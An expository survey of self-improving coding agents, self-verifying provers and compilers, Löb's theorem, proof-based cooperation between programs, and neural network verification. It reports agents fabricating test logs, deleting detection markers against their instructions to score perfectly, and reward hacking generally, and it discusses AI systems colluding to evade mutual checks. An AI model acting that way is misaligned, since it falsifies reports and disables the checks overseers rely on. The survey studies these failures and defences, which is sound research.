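The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates about $13,000 for a SWE-bench run of either its own method or the Darwin Gödel Machine, and $1,500 for Polyglot. Most of this cost comes from the tests, which are also imprecise. A success rate of 50% on 60 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 points. The overall rise from 20% to 50% is too large to be due to chance, but a small gain from a single change could easily be due to chance.

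### Choosing which version to build on

A high score also doesn't mean that an agent is good at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, judged an agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. They compared this method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and a related system called SICA, starting all three from the same agent. The last two columns show how closely each method's estimates matched the best score that an agent's descendants achieved, where 1 is a perfect correlation:

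| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot | Correlation, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The top two methods on SWE-bench differ by only two tasks out of 60. The evidence that scores are a poor guide to later improvement is stronger. The new method also used less than half as much computer time as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench.

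Wang and colleagues proved that a system with perfect information about what each agent's descendants would achieve could imitate a Gödel machine. But they assumed that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every self-change uses the same amount. Schmidhuber's machine runs only once, and searching for proofs uses up some of its time. The result therefore applies to a much easier problem, and the system Wang and colleagues built has only estimates, based on test results, of what descendants would achieve.

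Later systems can change more of themselves. In Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' *Hyperagents* (2026), the system can also change its procedure for proposing changes, although the rules for testing agents and choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a system by Liu and colleagues that scored higher than earlier ones, reaching 78.3% on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system used a newer language model, so these scores alone don't show that its method of self-improvement is better.

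### When the score misleads

The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes output false reports of using tools. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case in which the program wrote a false record of tests that had never run, then used that record as evidence that its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use self-improvement to reduce agents' false claims about using tools. They added markers to the records of real tool use, checked whether the model's text imitated them, and gave agents a higher score for avoiding false claims. They hid the checking code from the agents, but the markers were in code that the agents could edit. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 by removing the markers, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The check could then no longer detect false claims, even if the agent still made them. The researchers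 found the problem because they had a record of every change to the code.

This problem, called reward hacking, is common. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly rewrote code to improve a score. The score improved but performance on the real task did not in 73.8% of attempts on one set of tasks and 46.8% on another.

One protection is to choose rewrites by results that the agent can't see. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that does this when it rewrites the code of an AI research agent. In eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that people had developed over two years. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although the system hadn't selected for this.

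Another approach is to improve the tests along with the agent. In Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues' *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a program that reviews code evolves alongside the program that writes it. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it does better against a fixed set of reliable judgements, so the system still relies on judgements from outside the loop. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of new coding tasks, compared with 75.0% for one developed with a fixed evaluator.

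Moser and colleagues used the recursion theorem to prove that no automatic test that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. They considered programs that should output 1. Suppose the current program outputs 0. A proposed replacement can get its own text, run the test on itself, and output 0 if the test accepts it or 1 if the test rejects it. The test is wrong either way. A Gödel machine with true axioms makes only one of these errors. It may miss an improvement, but it won't accept a change that its axioms rule out. The Darwin Gödel Machine can make both errors.

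If the test only has to consider a limited number of programs and run each for a limited time, it can run them all and be right about the results. But Moser and colleagues also constructed a series of changes in which every change raises this limited score while true performance falls.

### Provers and compilers with proofs about themselves

Researchers have had more success with narrower claims than "this rewrite will make the future better". A claim such as "this compiler preserves the meaning of programs" has an exact specification and doesn't depend on what the machine will meet in its lifetime. The table lists results for four systems:

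| Program | Fact proved | Formal system used | What people still had to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CakeML, a compiler | Its machine code behaves as its source code specifies, unless it runs out of memory | Higher-order logic, in the prover HOL4 | HOL4, the descriptions of the language and processor, and the hardware |
| Milawa, a prover: its own proof | Anything its stronger checkers accept also has a proof under its basic rules | Milawa's own logic | The basic checker, its logic, the software running it and the hardware |
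| Milawa: a later outside proof | It prints as theorems only statements that are true | Higher-order logic, in HOL4 | HOL4, the description of the processor, and the hardware |
| Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean | Parts of the checker follow a formal description of Lean's rules; the full proof was unfinished in 2024 | Lean | Lean's existing checker, some unproved assumptions about its rules, and the compiler |
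| HOL Light, a prover | A model of its core is sound without the axiom that infinite sets exist; with that axiom, it is sound if a stronger axiom holds | HOL Light for the first result, and HOL Light plus the stronger axiom for the second | HOL Light's running code, the match between the model and that code, and the axioms |

The CakeML compiler is written in the language it compiles. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues proved the compiler correct in 2014 and then ran it on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4. This produced machine code for the compiler and a proof that the machine code does what the source code specifies, so they didn't have to trust another compiler to translate it.

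Milawa is closer to a Gödel machine because it can replace its own proof checker. Jared Davis began with a small checker that accepts only very basic steps. It checked a proof that anything a more powerful checker accepts can also be proved in those basic steps, and Milawa then switched to the more powerful checker. Davis repeated this several times. Each replacement allows shorter proofs but no new theorems, so Milawa needs to prove only that the new checker accepts nothing the old rules couldn't prove, not that it is the best choice.

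A faulty checker might accept a false proof of its own correctness, so the later proof by Myreen and Davis is stronger evidence because a different prover checked it. Their proof covers Milawa's logic, the 2,000 lines of code in its core and the machine code that runs them. Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is useful as an independent second checker for Lean, even without a finished proof of its own correctness.

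John Harrison's 2006 work on HOL Light came closest to having a theorem prover establish its own soundness. HOL Light's core is only about 400 lines of code, and Harrison used HOL Light to reason about a detailed model of that core, without the part that handles new definitions. He proved a weaker version of the logic sound without adding any axioms. For the full version, he had to add an axiom that a very large set exists, because Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

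## What can a program not prove or predict about itself?

Because of Gödel's result, Harrison had to add an axiom before he could prove HOL Light's full logic sound. That result is one of several theorems about what programs can't find out about themselves. They all depend on self-reference, as when a program gets its own text. The easiest to prove is about whether a program will ever stop.

### Will it ever stop?

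Dijkstra's remainder program stops if d is greater than 0 and runs forever if d is 0. But no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program would stop on that input, even when given the program's full text. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and the result is now called the halting theorem.

To prove this, suppose that someone has written such a test, H. We can then write a program C that ignores its input and follows three steps:

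1. Get the text of C.
2. Run H on that text to find out whether C stops.
3. If H's answer is "stops", loop forever. If the answer is "runs forever", stop.

C runs forever if H outputs that C stops, and stops if H outputs that C runs forever. H is wrong about C either way, so no such test exists.

Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs do. Here, a program's behaviour means the output it gives for each input, or the lack of one if it never stops. Rice's theorem is that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no program can always decide correctly whether a given program has it. For example, no program can always tell whether a given program prints 7 for every input. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is less than 100 lines long, because that is a property of its text, which a program can check by counting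 the lines.

The proof uses the same construction as Moser and colleagues' result about tests for improvements. If a test could always decide correctly whether a program has the property, a program could run that test on its own text. It could then behave like a program that lacks the property if the answer was "yes", or like one that has it if the answer was "no", so the test would be wrong about that program.

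### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems rule out tests that work for every program. People can still prove facts about a particular program, as Dijkstra did for his remainder program and the seL4 team did for a whole kernel. A test can also be right every time it answers "yes" or "no", if it is allowed to answer "don't know" sometimes.

Programmers can avoid many of the hard cases by writing programs that are easy to analyse. If a loop's number of repetitions is fixed before it starts, the loop is certain to end, so a program that uses only such loops always stops. But any programming language in which every program is certain to stop leaves out some tasks that an always-stopping program in another language can perform.

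Because real computers have finite memory, a test could get around the halting theorem in principle, but not in practice. A computer that runs for more steps than it has states, without outside input, has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. The test could run any program for that long and see whether it stops, but, as in planning, there are far too many states.

The contradiction also has a finite version. Suppose a test needs slightly less than one gigabyte of memory and gives the correct answer for every program that needs up to one gigabyte. The contrary program C needs as much memory as the test plus a little for its extra instructions, so it fits into one gigabyte, and the test is wrong about it. A reliable test therefore needs more memory than the programs it tests.

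### Doing the opposite of a forecast

Suppose the delivery robot's program includes a procedure that predicts the robot's choices. If the program runs this procedure at a fork in the corridor and then sends the robot the way it did not predict, the prediction is wrong, however accurate the procedure is in other cases.

The trouble is that the robot can see the forecast. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that nobody can accurately predict a person who does the opposite of every prediction they hear, unless the predictor keeps the prediction secret. An engineer with a faster computer could run a copy of the robot's program, see it turn left and write "left" in a notebook the robot never sees. There is also a problem if the robot always follows the forecast, because "left" and "right" are then both correct forecasts,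 and whoever picks the forecast controls the robot.

A similar argument shows that no general method can always forecast a program's choice faster than the program makes it. Suppose a forecaster could take any program that chooses left or right within an hour and correctly forecast its choice within half an hour, on the same computer. We could write a program that runs this forecaster on its own text for up to half an hour and then does the opposite of the forecast, or goes left if there isn't one. This program always chooses within an hour, but the forecaster can't correctly forecast its choice in time, which contradicts our assumption. Many individual programs are still easy to forecast. For example, if a program counts to a billion and then goes left, an observer can forecast its choice without doing the counting.

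The same limit applies to proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a program called AntiBot, which has two possible actions, C and D. AntiBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will choose D. If it finds one, it chooses C, and otherwise it chooses D. If its formal system proves only true statements, it can't find such a proof, because finding one would make AntiBot choose C and so make the proved statement false. AntiBot therefore chooses D. We have just proved this, but AntiBot's formal system has no proof of it within k symbols. A longer proof exists, since one can go through every text of up to k symbols and show that none is the proof AntiBot needs, but that may take more work than AntiBot's own search.

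### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. We can encode sentences and proofs as numbers, so PA can express facts about its own proofs. Let S be PA or any stronger formal system whose axioms a program can list, and let □P stand for "S proves P".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if S is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then S doesn't prove the sentence "S is consistent". Löb's theorem, a more general result that Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that if S proves □P → P ("if S proves P, then P is true"), then S proves P.

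*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a limit on trust. One system trusts another about a statement P if the first can prove "if the second system proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, a system can trust itself about P only if it can already prove P.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- **Recording:** if S proves a sentence, S also proves that the sentence is provable, because it can check the proof.
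- **Combining:** S proves that if X → Y and X are both provable, so is Y.
- **Inner recording:** S proves □X → □□X, which is the recording rule stated inside S.

It also uses a sentence L that means "if this sentence is provable, then P". Gödel showed how to construct such sentences, much as a programmer can write a program that prints its own text. Now suppose that S proves □P → P. It then proves each of the following:

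| Step | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | The meaning of L |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → P) | Step 1, recording and combining |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Step 2 and combining |
| 4 | □L → □□L | Inner recording |
| 5 | □L → □P | Steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □P → P | What we supposed |
| 7 | □L → P | Steps 5 and 6 |
| 8 | L | Steps 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □L | Step 8 and recording |
| 10 | P | Steps 7 and 9 |

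Step 8 is the surprising one. Step 7 means the same thing as L, so proving step 7 also proves L. Proving L meets the condition in step 7, so P follows.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is the sentence "0 = 1". If S proved its own consistency, it would prove that "0 = 1" is not provable. It would then prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", since an "if" sentence with a false condition is true. By Löb's theorem, S would prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

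### Trusting a new version's proofs

Suppose the delivery robot opens a fire door only after it has proved in S that opening the door is safe. Its programmers offer it a new version of its program, which uses the same axioms but finds proofs faster. Before installing it, the robot has to prove that the new version will open fire doors only when that is safe.

The new version will open a door once it has proved that doing so is safe. The robot therefore needs to prove "if S proves that opening this door is safe, then it is safe" for every door the new version might meet. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for the doors the robot can already prove safe. The robot couldn't even approve an exact copy of itself in this way.

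Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They were looking for agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A commenter in the online discussion *AI reflection problem* explained that a program can check any single proof its modified self produces, but to justify the modification, it has to prove in advance that all of those proofs will be right.

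*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs. The assistant uses the same formal system and reports that it has proved A, a sentence that would permit the machine to act. The machine can conclude only that A is provable, not that A is true, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it can already predict the result. Checking may even be impossible, because a short argument can show that a proof of A exists when the proof is too long for any computer to write out.

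The machine's designers can solve both problems by letting it act on "A is provable" as well as on A. Milawa's designer made a similar decision for changes of proof checker, accepting a proof that a basic proof exists in place of the basic proof itself. But Weaver shows that this rule doesn't cover every case, because the machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half.

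The machine might also prove that every sentence in a series A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, but be unable to prove that they are all true. Let A(n) be "the number n is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1". S can prove that all of these sentences are provable. If n isn't the code of such a proof, S can prove A(n) by a short calculation. If it is, S is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including A(n). But if S could prove that they are all true, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

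Some rewrites don't require this kind of trust. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that people can prove properties of a whole system that rewrites itself if every change it makes to itself has to carry a proof. For example, the robot's programmers could prove from the new version's code that it never opens a fire door unless a particular sensor reads "clear". That proof doesn't assume that whatever the new version later proves will be true. But it doesn't help when the new version has to decide what is safe by reasoning that nobody has done yet.

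### What it costs to get around the obstacle

A system can prove that a weaker system is sound. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA), and let each later system contain the one before it plus every sentence of the form "if the previous system proves A, then A". A robot that uses S₁₀ can approve a new version that uses S₉, which can approve one that uses S₈. After ten rewrites the robot uses S₀, which is PA, and can't approve another version that uses PA. Each rewrite also leaves the robot able to prove less, although rewriting was meant to improve it.

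Weaver's solution adds a second notion, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. His extended system can infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. It can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is assertible too. If S proves only true sentences about numbers, the extended system never proves that a false one is assertible, so designers could let the robot act on any sentence it proves assertible. But the robot still can't conclude that the sentence is true. The designers' confidence in the rule comes from Weaver's proof, which assumes that S is sound.

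*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge used in philosophy and game theory. If □P means "the agent knows P", these logics include the rule □P → P, because nobody can know something false. The agent knows this rule too. If it can also think about sentences like L, Löb's argument leads to the absurd result that it knows everything, including contradictions.

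Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics with weaker rules. A logic that keeps self-reference and the rule that whatever is known is true must give up something else, such as the rule that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. Dropping that second rule may be acceptable for people, who often don't realise what they know. But if a robot's knowledge consists of whatever S proves, its designers can't drop the rule, because it is a fact about S.

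*Logical Induction* (2016) instead presents a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for improving those probabilities over time. Suppose we ask a program that uses this method how likely a statement is, given that the program will later assign it a probability above 95%. The program will answer "at least about 95%", even if it now assigns the statement a low probability, so in this sense it trusts its future estimates.

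The method makes an exception for paradoxical sentences, such as "my future probability for this sentence will be below 50%". On the condition that the future probability is exactly 50%, the sentence is false, so the program gives it a very low probability. If the condition is only that the future probability will be extremely close to 50%, the program gives the sentence a probability of about 50%. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the general trust property likewise gives the program only limited precision about its later beliefs. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the method is far too slow to use in practice.

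In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove that certain agents that maximise expected utility have no reason to modify themselves. One proof covers agents that choose their responses to every possible situation in a single calculation, which isn't feasible for a powerful agent. Another covers agents that decide one situation at a time, but it has to assume that their decisions in different situations don't work against each other. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable because it is close to assuming that the agent already trusts itself.

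### Can arithmetic prove its own consistency after all?

Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, accepts Gödel's theorem but argues that people have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Gödel expressed consistency as a single sentence, "for all x, x is not the code of a proof that 0 = 1". Artemov argues that the mathematician David Hilbert, who first asked for consistency proofs, meant an infinite series of statements, one for each actual proof, that the proof doesn't end in a contradiction.

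The two differ because PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of structures with extra, "non-standard" numbers, and "for all x" covers those too. In some of these structures, a non-standard number counts as the code of a proof that 0 = 1, although it matches no proof that anyone could write down.

Artemov proves the whole series with what he calls a selector proof. It consists of a procedure that takes any number n and produces a proof in PA of the nth statement, and a single proof in PA that the procedure always works. PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, though not for all its sentences at once. The procedure finds the most complicated formula in the proof with code n, then uses the definition for that formula's level to show that every axiom in the proof is true and that every step preserves truth. Truth is therefore an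 invariant, like those in Dijkstra's proofs. Since "0 = 1" is false, it can't be the last line.

A trick procedure can satisfy the same formal conditions. Given n, it checks whether n is the code of a proof that 0 = 1. If it isn't, the procedure writes out that check as a proof. If it is, PA is inconsistent, so the procedure can derive any statement. Weaver used this argument, which gives no reason to believe that PA is consistent. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov replies that a consistency proof must also make sense as an ordinary mathematical argument, which his does and the trick doesn't. He adds that Gödel's approach needs a similar judgement, since PA can prove some contrived versions of the consistency sentence.

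Artemov concludes that no logical barrier prevents AI systems from verifying themselves. This seems too strong for the robot with the fire doors. A selector proof deals with one proof at a time, and the robot can already check its new version's proofs one at a time. It lacks a single theorem about all of them, and Artemov agrees that PA can't turn his proof into a proof of Gödel's sentence.

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that PA can also prove the consistency of infinitely many stronger systems in this form. But PA can't do so for any system that includes PA and Gödel's consistency sentence, so the method doesn't let a program approve successors of arbitrary strength.

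### Choosing between $5 and $10

A program that can prove facts about its own choices may also choose badly because of those proofs. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. A program can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It works as follows:

1. Search for a proof of the sentence F: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."
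2. If the search finds a proof, take the $5.
3. If the search reaches its limit without finding one, take the $10.

F looks false, so the program ought to take the $10. But if there were a proof of F, the program would find it and take the $5. The first half of F would then be true, because the program would get $5. The second half would also be true, because the program wouldn't take the $10, and an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows. So if F is provable, F is true. The program's formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves F. If the search limit is high enough, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

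F ends up true only because the program acted on it. Thinking for longer doesn't help the program, because the proof contains no mistake.

*Embedded Agency* discusses several repairs:

- **Look for short proofs first.** The program could search for any proof about the results of its actions and act on the first one it finds. In this simple case the proof that $10 gives $10 is very short, so the program takes the $10. In a complicated world the honest proof may be long, while the misleading one stays short.
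- **Add uncertainty.** The program could allow for hardware faults, so that it is never certain what it will do. But if it is 95% sure that it faces the original problem, the misleading proof still works within that 95%. It may also expect to take the $10 only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and so associate the $10 with disaster.
- **Experiment at random.** The program could occasionally take an action that it couldn't have predicted and learn from the result. This works in many cases, but the results of a rare, unpredictable action can differ from those of a habit. A security guard might get away with a single random theft, yet an employer who could read the guard's intentions would never hire someone who planned to steal.

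The program could also do the opposite of whatever it proves about its own actions, taking the $10 whenever it proves that it won't. A sound system then has no such proof, because finding one would make it false. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a case where this rule leads to a bad choice. A troll will blow up a bridge if the robot crosses it only because the robot's formal system is inconsistent. Suppose the robot could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its system were inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The robot therefore doesn't cross, even though the bridge would have been safe.

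The choice between $5 and $10 is easy for an outside observer using McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can". The observer cuts the program's output line, feeds in "take the $10", and sees that the program gets $10. The observer has already decided where the program ends and the rest of the world begins, but a program reasoning about itself has to draw that boundary itself. Where to cut becomes unclear if the world also contains copies of the program or accurate predictions of it.

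### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose two delivery robots from rival firms meet at a pair of heavy doors. Each robot can hold a door for the other, which costs it 1 point and gives the other 2. Each starts with 1 point:

| | Second robot holds the door | Second robot doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First robot holds the door | 2 points each | First 0, second 3 |
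| First robot doesn't | First 3, second 0 | 1 point each |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each robot does better by not holding the door, whatever the other does, but both do better if both hold the door than if neither does. If each robot can read the other's code before it decides, a robot could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then it would refuse to help a copy with one changed comment.

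*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as FairBot's formal system is sound, no other program can defect while FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. One might expect both proof searches to fail, because each FairBot seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

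Löb's original theorem doesn't prove this, because it puts no limit on the length of a proof. Critch's version concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a limit f(k) on the length of its proof. Suppose the formal system proves that, for every k,

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

Then, for some number, the system proves that p(k) is true for every larger k. The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough to leave room for proofs about other proofs. In an efficient formal system, growing faster than the logarithm of k is enough.

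For the FairBots, p(k) is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", and f(k) is k. If this statement has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so the statement is true. This satisfies the theorem's condition, so the FairBots cooperate for every sufficiently large k. Likewise, the five-and-ten program took the $5 because a proof of the result was enough to bring it about.

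Critch proves a similar result for any two programs that reliably cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate, as long as their search limits are large enough. The programs could come from different firms and use different programming languages. But the method is far from practical, because an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^1699 texts of 1,000 characters, more than any computer could search. The result also assumes that each program reads the code that the other will really run.

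### A computer-checked version

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published a version of this theory that Lean's proof checker has verified. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The verified version confirms that FairBot, which the researchers call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates with itself when k is large.

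It also settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that had been open since 2022. CupodBot cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that the other program will defect. The two programs have the same code, except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. In the formal system that Duclaux and colleagues chose, swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. In either case, one program cooperates and the other defects. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

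By the same symmetry, two CupodBots defect against each other when k is large, although each cooperates by default. Each defects because it finds a proof that the other will defect, just as two DupocBots cooperate because each finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues worry about AI systems cooperating in ways people don't want. Some safety methods use AI systems to check each other's work, and these would fail if the systems colluded. In simulations with eight programs, giving the programs more information about each other generally increased both how much cooperation they could sustain and how much emerged as successful programs became more common. Limiting what AI systems can learn about each other might therefore make collusion harder.

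Some outcomes are still unknown. One program cooperates with everyone except CupodBot, which it recognises by its exact code. It will cooperate with DupocBot, but only because its search for a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot fails. DupocBot has to prove, in at most k symbols, that this search of up to k symbols finds nothing. As with AntiBot, such a proof can be longer than the limit on the search. Whether it fits here is tied to an open question about a bounded form of Gödel's consistency sentence, "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". A sound system can prove this sentence for any particular n, but nobody knows whether it can always do so in about n symbols.

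## Can the abilities of a neural network be proved?

The remainder program, the seL4 kernel and FairBot all consist of instructions that a proof can follow one at a time. A neural network is much harder to reason about. It consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights and adds up the results. A network often has billions of weights. Training sets them, rather than a programmer, by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on examples.

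Dijkstra's three aids to reasoning don't help much here. Abstraction relies on named sub-procedures with known jobs, which training doesn't produce. Induction relies on an invariant, which programmers can usually supply because they had a reason for writing the loop, but training doesn't supply one. The remaining aid is enumeration, which means checking every case. The most common kind of neuron, a ReLU, outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, so a proof has two cases to consider for each neuron. A network with 300 of these neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

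Neural networks also usually lack an exact specification. "r is the remainder" has an exact meaning, but nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures that show a stop sign. Researchers therefore work with properties they can state exactly. The most common is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input, such as making some pixels slightly lighter or darker, changes the network's answer.

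Most neural networks do a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stop, so the halting theorem doesn't rule out proving what they can do. The difficulty is finding a proof short enough to check.

### Carrying a range of inputs through the layers

Suppose a tiny network decides whether the delivery robot should brake. It receives two sensor readings, a and b, and has two neurons, h₁ and h₂:

- h₁ = max(0, a + b)
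- h₂ = max(0, a − b)
- score = h₁ − h₂ + 1

The robot brakes if the score is positive. We want to prove that it brakes whenever a is between 1 and 3 and b is between 0 and 2. There are infinitely many such readings, so we can't test them all.

Bound propagation carries the whole range of readings through the network at once. In its simplest form, it records only the lowest and highest value at each point. The sum a + b is between 1 and 5, so h₁ is too. The difference a − b is between −1 and 3, so h₂ is between 0 and 3. The score is therefore at least 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. This bound is correct but doesn't prove that the robot brakes. It is loose because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires a = 1, with the highest h₂, which requires a = 3.

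A better version keeps track of how each neuron depends on the readings. Since a + b is always positive, h₁ is exactly a + b. The graph of h₂ has a bend in it, but it never rises above the straight line 0.75(a − b) + 0.75, which meets it at both ends of the range. Substituting these into the score gives

score ≥ (a + b) − 0.75(a − b) − 0.75 + 1 = 0.25a + 1.75b + 0.25.

The right-hand side is smallest when a = 1 and b = 0, where it equals 0.5, so the score is always positive and the robot always brakes.

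If this bound had been too loose as well, we could have split the problem into two cases. When a is at least b, the score is 2b + 1, which is at least 1. When a is less than b, h₂ is 0 and the score is a + b + 1, which is at least 2. So the true minimum is 1. Splitting makes the bound exact, but each additional neuron we split can double the number of cases. Verifiers, the programs that prove properties of networks, therefore use straight-line bounds first and split only where those bounds fail.

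### What verifiers can handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers from 11 teams. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding inputs that violated another 1,182.

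The field is growing. The previous year's contest had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 there were 24 sets. The table shows some of them, with the number of adjustable numbers, or parameters, in each network:

| Network's job | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
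|---|---|---|
| Certify that a controller is safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | The safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| Classify messages to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence and its rewordings gets the same label |
| Advise pilots how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Ten properties of the advice, over ranges of five inputs |
| Classify small pictures, using a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't change the answer |
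| Classify photographs | 138 million | Changing between one and all of 150,528 pixel values doesn't change the answer |

The largest network is less impressive than its size suggests, because it accounts for only 18 problems, and some of those involve changing a single pixel. In another set, a robot's camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to make more mistakes. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of a standard set of small pictures correctly. Ladner and colleagues include six networks trained for verification, one of which gets 83.5% of these pictures right. α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, gets 57.2% right, with proofs for 35.5%.

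Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed verifier as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. To catch false proofs, the organisers include problems with hidden counterexamples, and they eventually want to require a checkable proof for every property a verifier reports as true. Checking verifiers' answers matters more as AI systems begin to write verifiers. Claude Code wrote most of the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, and Vibecheck settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner.

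Most of these properties are weak evidence of ability. To prove that a network can do a task, we need a statement about all the inputs the task involves. A proof that a network's answer for one photograph stays the same when the photograph changes slightly doesn't cover other photographs, or show that the answer was right. The safety certificates in the first row of the table cover every state within their limits, but those states have only two to six dimensions.

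### Shorter proofs for a network that finds a maximum

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved statements of this kind about very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained 151 of these transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible inputs.

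There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can run the network on all of them. This exhaustive testing is a brute-force proof of the network's exact accuracy, and it takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion. Gross and colleagues stopped at four numbers because a fifth would multiply the number of inputs by 64.

To find shorter proofs, the researchers worked out how the networks do the task, a kind of reverse engineering called mechanistic interpretability. Each network has one attention head, a part that sets how much weight each input number gets. The weight is multiplied by about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, so if the two largest numbers are 20 and 21, the 21 gets about three-quarters of the weight. Another part of the network then copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers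 removed its effect from the attention weights, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 99.93%.

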